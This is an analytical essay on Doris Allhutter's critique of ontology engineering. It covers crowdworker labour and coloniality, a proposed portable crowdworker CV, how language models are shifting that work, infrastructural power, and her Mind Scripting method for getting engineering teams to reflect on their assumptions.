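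Coloniality avoids these problems because it doesn't require one country to rule another, or ever to have done so. Casilli also applies it inside rich countries, where platforms draw on the cheap labour of women and racial minorities. On this reading, Fossati's American workers don't contradict Allhutter's argument. But a concept that covers badly paid workers in both Ohio and Manila can't by itself explain why work flows from one to the other. Differences in wages and command of English would explain much of that, and a worker in Manila may prefer the task to the local alternatives. Allhutter could answer that colonial history helped produce both the wage gap and the widespread English. This is plausible for the Philippines, a former American colony, but it has to be argued country by country.

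### A CV for crowdworkers

Some people in the field tried to improve the workers' position. Sarasua and Thimm noted that each marketplace kept its own records, so workers who moved to a new one had to start with no record. They gave the example of Alice, who applies on a new marketplace for a task judging the tone of Spanish websites. She has a Spanish qualification from one marketplace, has completed equivalent tasks on another and has done similar work very well on a third. The requester sees only her empty record on the new marketplace and may choose a worse worker.

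Sarasua and Thimm proposed a portable work history that would list Alice's interests, qualifications and completed tasks, and that she could choose to share. It took the form of an ontology, with classes for workers' and requesters' experience. They also suggested adding ratings of requesters for generosity, fairness, promptness and communication. They took these criteria from Turkopticon, a tool that workers on Mechanical Turk were already using to review the people who hired them.

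This counts against the idea that the whole field saw workers as interchangeable, but it only partly answers Allhutter. The paper presents a data model and leaves the system for managing the CVs to future work. Requesters would still write most of the evaluations, and a portable record can spread an unfair rating as easily as a good one. A better record might win Alice more tasks, and perhaps more specialised ones, but it would not give her a say in which questions the ontologist asks.

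### Language models and the crowd

There is now less reason to hire these crowds, because current language models can draft a hierarchy of classes from a plain description and answer thousands of questions like "Is every Heart an Organ?" for very little money. The comparison in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* tested this kind of replacement, since crowdworkers had written the original sentences.

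People still help check ontologies. *Human-centric Evaluation of Semantic Resources* (2026), a review of 144 papers from 15 years of research, argues that software alone can't judge whether an ontology represents its subject correctly. The Dagstuhl group took much the same view in 2014. But much of the research it covers predates today's models, so the review can't establish how much of the checking those models could now do. The checkers may also be experts or students rather than paid crowds.

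If a model drafts the ontology, an ontologist who used to write the questions may spend the day accepting or rejecting the model's suggestions, which is roughly what Mortensen's workers did for 2 cents a time. The ontologist will be far better paid and can still change the design, so the old hierarchy survives in part, but the two jobs look more alike than they did in 2013.

Much of the low-paid work has probably moved to an earlier stage, the training of AI systems. Casilli was already describing image tagging, transcription and translation as AI training in 2017, and companies now also pay people to write and rate the answers that language models learn from. Anyone with the records could find out which workers approved an ontology's link between "heart" and "organ", but a rating used in training changes a model's weights in ways that nobody can trace back to a particular worker. The manifesto's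 advice to tell workers how others will use their contributions has therefore become harder to follow.

Whether the hierarchy has also grown is much less certain. Casilli's figures for the size of the workforce, such as 24 million people on Freelancer.com, count registered users, many of whom may do little or no work. The $1.38 estimate is from 2010, when the tasks were different. Some of the people who now rate answers are doctors, lawyers or programmers, whose pay and bargaining power are very different from those of someone tagging images. To settle this, researchers would need the hourly earnings, location and working conditions of everyone who contributes to a model. This information would be hardest to get for people who work for subcontractors. Casilli cites a 2015 study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues in which some platform users gathered tasks and passed them on to others locally.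 He adds that the people at the end of such a chain don't know whom they are working for.

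## Case three: asking engineers to examine their own assumptions

Allhutter uses the concept of infrastructural power to connect her arguments about meaning and labour, and she offers engineers a method for addressing that power.

### Infrastructural power

Infrastructural power, as Allhutter uses the term, is old power relations in new material form. A class in an ontology could be one such form, and so could the box on a crowdwork platform where a requester types in a price. (The sociologist Michael Mann had already used "infrastructural power" in the 1980s for a state's ability to carry out its decisions across its territory, which is a different idea.)

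The Stanford experiments on SNOMED CT are not Allhutter's example, but they show how the arguments about meaning and labour are connected. Workers answered yes-or-no questions, which gave them little room to say that a question was badly put, and at 2 or 3 cents an answer they had little reason to spend time explaining why. The question format and pay rate kept the work cheap, but they also limited whose knowledge could affect the vocabulary.

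In her 2022 abstract, in the collection by Iliadis and colleagues, Allhutter also counts stories and feelings as part of the infrastructure, including the promise of a smart and prosperous future and people's attachment to the spirit of sharing and working together. This may help explain why so many people contribute voluntarily. She wants a single concept that covers every scale, presumably from a modeller choosing a class name to the global division of labour.

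Researchers who make the simpler claim that systems contain bias focus on data and outputs. Mehrabi and colleagues could count the prejudiced statements in a knowledge base, remove them and count again. On Allhutter's account, a knowledge base could pass every test of this kind while the same experts still designed it and the same workers still checked it for a few cents. Her concept also suggests why errors might keep affecting the same groups, which a list of biased statements can't explain.

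But the concept is much harder to test. Allhutter gives no way to tell whether one system embodies more infrastructural power than another, so it would be difficult to show that a reform had reduced that power. She presents the concept as an attempt at a theory, and for now it is mostly useful for deciding where to look for such power.

### Why ask the engineers?

If unexamined assumptions carry old hierarchies into new systems, one remedy is to help people notice their assumptions, as Allhutter's deconstructive design tries to do. "Deconstruction" here means showing that people made an idea that seems natural, and that they could make it differently. She set out the procedure in 2010 in *A Deconstructivist Methodology for Software Engineering*, which she described as "conceptual work in progress".

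Allhutter starts by distinguishing the beliefs people profess from the ones that guide what they do. Interviews mostly collect professed beliefs. Other researchers had recommended joining a team and watching it work, and she agrees that this shows how the team usually does things. But it doesn't show what the members' habits mean to them or give them a chance to judge whether those habits are any good.

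She also distances herself from value-sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues introduced and that puts values such as justice and welfare at the centre of a project. Allhutter wants a team to look first at its own cooperation, and to ask who in the team gets to decide what counts as good, and on what basis. She borrows three questions from research on how organisations learn, which an ontology team might apply like this:

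- **Are we doing things right?** The team checks that the reasoner finds no contradictions.
- **Are we doing the right things?** The team checks that the ontology can answer the questions its users have.
- **Do we think this is right because powerful people, or widely held beliefs, support it?** The team looks at where its own standards came from.

According to Allhutter, software developers routinely ask the first two questions but have no established practice for the third.

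### The procedure

The participants are the members of a development team, preferably with different professional backgrounds. The procedure has three steps.

First, the team picks a "boundary object", something that several groups share but understand differently. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer coined the term in a 1989 study of a zoology museum. Allhutter gives the example of software quality. A programmer might take quality to mean that the program rarely crashes, while an interface designer might take it to mean that a beginner can use it. The two can work together for months without finding out that they disagree.

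Second, the team uses Mind Scripting to find out what the object means to its members, who write down memories connected with it and then analyse the texts together. Allhutter treats the texts as stories through which developers make sense of their experience, so what a writer takes for granted matters more than whether the memory is accurate. The group looks for agreement as well as disagreement between the texts, because a shared assumption can keep the group from considering alternatives. The members should then be able to see their own habits as an outsider would, at least for a while.

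Third, the team renegotiates what the object means. The members don't have to agree, as long as everyone knows what the others mean. Some ontologists gave nearly opposite advice, telling groups that couldn't agree to find a vaguer concept. Differences in meaning are also harder to express in an ontology than in a conversation, because the software needs definite statements to reason from. The team could create two classes instead of one, or attach a note about the dispute, but the software won't use the note in its reasoning.

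The 2010 paper has little detail on how to read the texts, but a related method, collective memory-work, gives a better idea. *Engaging in collective memory-work online* (Hamm, Corcoran and Weiner, 2022) describes it as group research and learning on a topic of shared interest. Feminists in West Germany, among them the sociologist Frigga Haug, developed it in the 1980s. Participants typically write about one remembered scene in the third person, which gives them some distance from it. The group then checks each text for clichés, contradictions and gaps, such as a person in the scene who seems to have no wishes of their own.

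Allhutter linked her method to both this tradition and infrastructural power in the chapter "Memory Traces in Society-Technology Relations: How to Produce Cracks in Infrastructural Power". It appeared in *Reader Collective Memory-Work*, edited by Hamm (2021), which combines translations of the early German texts with essays on later adaptations. The book was not peer reviewed.

### What happened when people tried it

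By 2010, Allhutter had used Mind Scripting in two case studies with commercial development teams. In the research that produced the method, she and her colleagues concluded that unspoken ideas about gender, age, ethnicity and sexuality gave social meaning to decisions that looked purely technical. Allhutter doesn't describe the teams or their products in the 2010 paper, and she writes that turning the method into a lasting routine would take more research. She published an article devoted to Mind Scripting in 2012.

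The Elise Richter project was supposed to provide some of that research, since its plan to work with development teams included an evaluation, according to the Austrian Academy of Sciences. The final report on the Austrian Science Fund's website gives no results from a development team.

The best-documented later use involved researchers who try to remove bias from machine learning, one of the three groups in her fieldwork. In January 2020, Allhutter and Bettina Berendt, a computer scientist at KU Leuven in Belgium, ran a session in Barcelona at the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, then known as FAT*. ACM FAT*'s *CRAFT Sessions in the Plenary Room* lists the session as "Deconstructing FAT", with attendance limited to 25 people. The organisers had chosen a panel of fairness researchers from several disciplines to do a deconstruction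 exercise, and the other participants were to help untangle how discrimination, everyday habits and technical concepts were connected.

Such a session has many assumptions to examine. For example, a researcher who checks whether an algorithm recognises female chemists as often as male ones has already decided which groups to compare and accepted someone else's definition of a chemist. These decisions may be reasonable, but they can't be derived from a formula.

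The ACM FAT* (2020) timetable lists the session as a ninety-minute continuation on the last afternoon, but it doesn't include an earlier part. That November, Berendt gave an online talk about two "Deconstructing FAT" workshops, which had used panellists' written memories as material for Mind Scripting. The Cyprus Center for Algorithmic Transparency (2020) announced that the talk would discuss the lessons learned but didn't list any.

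ACM FAT*'s *CRAFT Proposal Template* said that the conference would not record the sessions and asked organisers for a report of up to 1,000 words by March 2020. It also asked them to explain in advance how they would know that participants had engaged with the problem. Neither the session description nor the announcement of Berendt's talk names an assumption that the panel uncovered or a research practice that anyone changed afterwards.

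### An illustration with an ontology team

None of these accounts shows ontology builders using Mind Scripting. The following session is hypothetical, and only illustrates how it might work for them.

Five people are building an ontology for a city's social services. They have copied the payroll system's rule that every carer is an employee (Carer ⊑ Employee). If a woman looks after her father and someone records her as his carer, the reasoner will infer that she is an employee, and the software may then prompt for her employer's name.

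The team picks "carer" as its boundary object. Each member writes half a page about a time when a relative needed looking after. One writes that his grandmother fell, that luckily his mother was "at home anyway", and that a carer came the following week. Someone points out that the word "carer" appears only when a paid person arrives. Two other texts follow the same pattern, in which a woman in the family does most of the looking after but the writer never calls it care.

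The team then replaces the rule with a narrower one, that every paid carer is both a carer and an employee (PaidCarer ⊑ Carer ⊓ Employee). This rule is still enough for the payroll system, and the ontology can now describe the daughter correctly.

The team could probably have learned this in ten minutes by phoning a charity for family carers. The session might also show them why nobody had thought of phoning, which could help with the next class as well as this one. But nobody on the team has worked as a live-in carer from abroad, so none of the texts mentions one, and the group could easily finish the exercise without noticing the omission.

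### What reflection can and can't change

The method depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to keep the discussion on the texts and stop it from turning into therapy or accusation. The facilitator will also have a theory about what the texts contain. One who expects to find assumptions about gender will probably find some in half a page about a grandmother, whether or not those assumptions affected the ontology. One safeguard would be to have two groups analyse the same texts separately and compare their conclusions.

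The method also needs a team willing to be frank. The hierarchies Allhutter wants to expose exist within the team itself, so a junior developer may hesitate to write an honest memory for a manager to analyze. In 2010 she offered companies practical reasons to take part, saying that a team could make better use of its members' different backgrounds and avoid stereotyping its users. By the final report, the aim was the "emancipatory transformation" of the relations between society and technology, which companies might be less willing to pay for.

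Willing participants may be scarce even among people who study bias for a living. "Deconstructing FAT" was part of CRAFT, a programme that the ACM FAT* conference had created for critics of the field. CRAFT's chairs, Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Seda Gürses, reported in a retrospective for the conference that only two of the 52 proposals came from computer scientists in its own community. They didn't know why, though they acknowledged the pressure on academics to publish. The figure covers only people who offered to run a session, so it is little guide to who attended, and many sessions were oversubscribed. But the conference had more than 600 attendees, so a session for 25 could reach only about 4 per cent of them.

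The chairs were also unhappy that very few of the groups in the programme worked directly with marginalised communities. One reason was that outsiders had to apply to a committee for help with the cost of attending. Mind Scripting can't make up for such absences, because a group can only analyse the memories of the people in it. For example, an ontology team could spend a whole day discussing its attitude to the crowdworkers who check its links without hearing from them or changing their pay.

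In the final report for the Austrian Science Fund, Allhutter argues that Mind Scripting is more than talk because it develops computer scientists' collective ability to change how they work. It does this, she says, by bringing out social conflicts that keep them from seeing the political side of their work. People can't decide to change a practice they haven't noticed, and a group that has noticed it is harder to ignore than one uneasy employee.

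This answer is strongest where the participants control what they want to change. Ontologists can usually rewrite a class. The researchers who ran the early crowdsourcing experiments also set the pay themselves, so if a session had changed their minds, they could have raised it the same week. The answer is weaker for an engineer at a large company, whose managers decide on the budget and the subcontractors. Even in a favourable case, it needs evidence that the finished ontology differs from one whose makers spent the same hours on an ordinary design review. Neither the 2010 paper nor the final report includes this comparison.

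Some of Allhutter's later work concerns requirements engineering, in which people decide what a system has to do before anyone builds it. Her 2021 talk "Why disciplinary boundaries make change hard" was about establishing critique in that field. Reflection seems likely to achieve more at this stage, because a team that has not yet fixed its requirements can still decide who will check the ontology and what to pay them.
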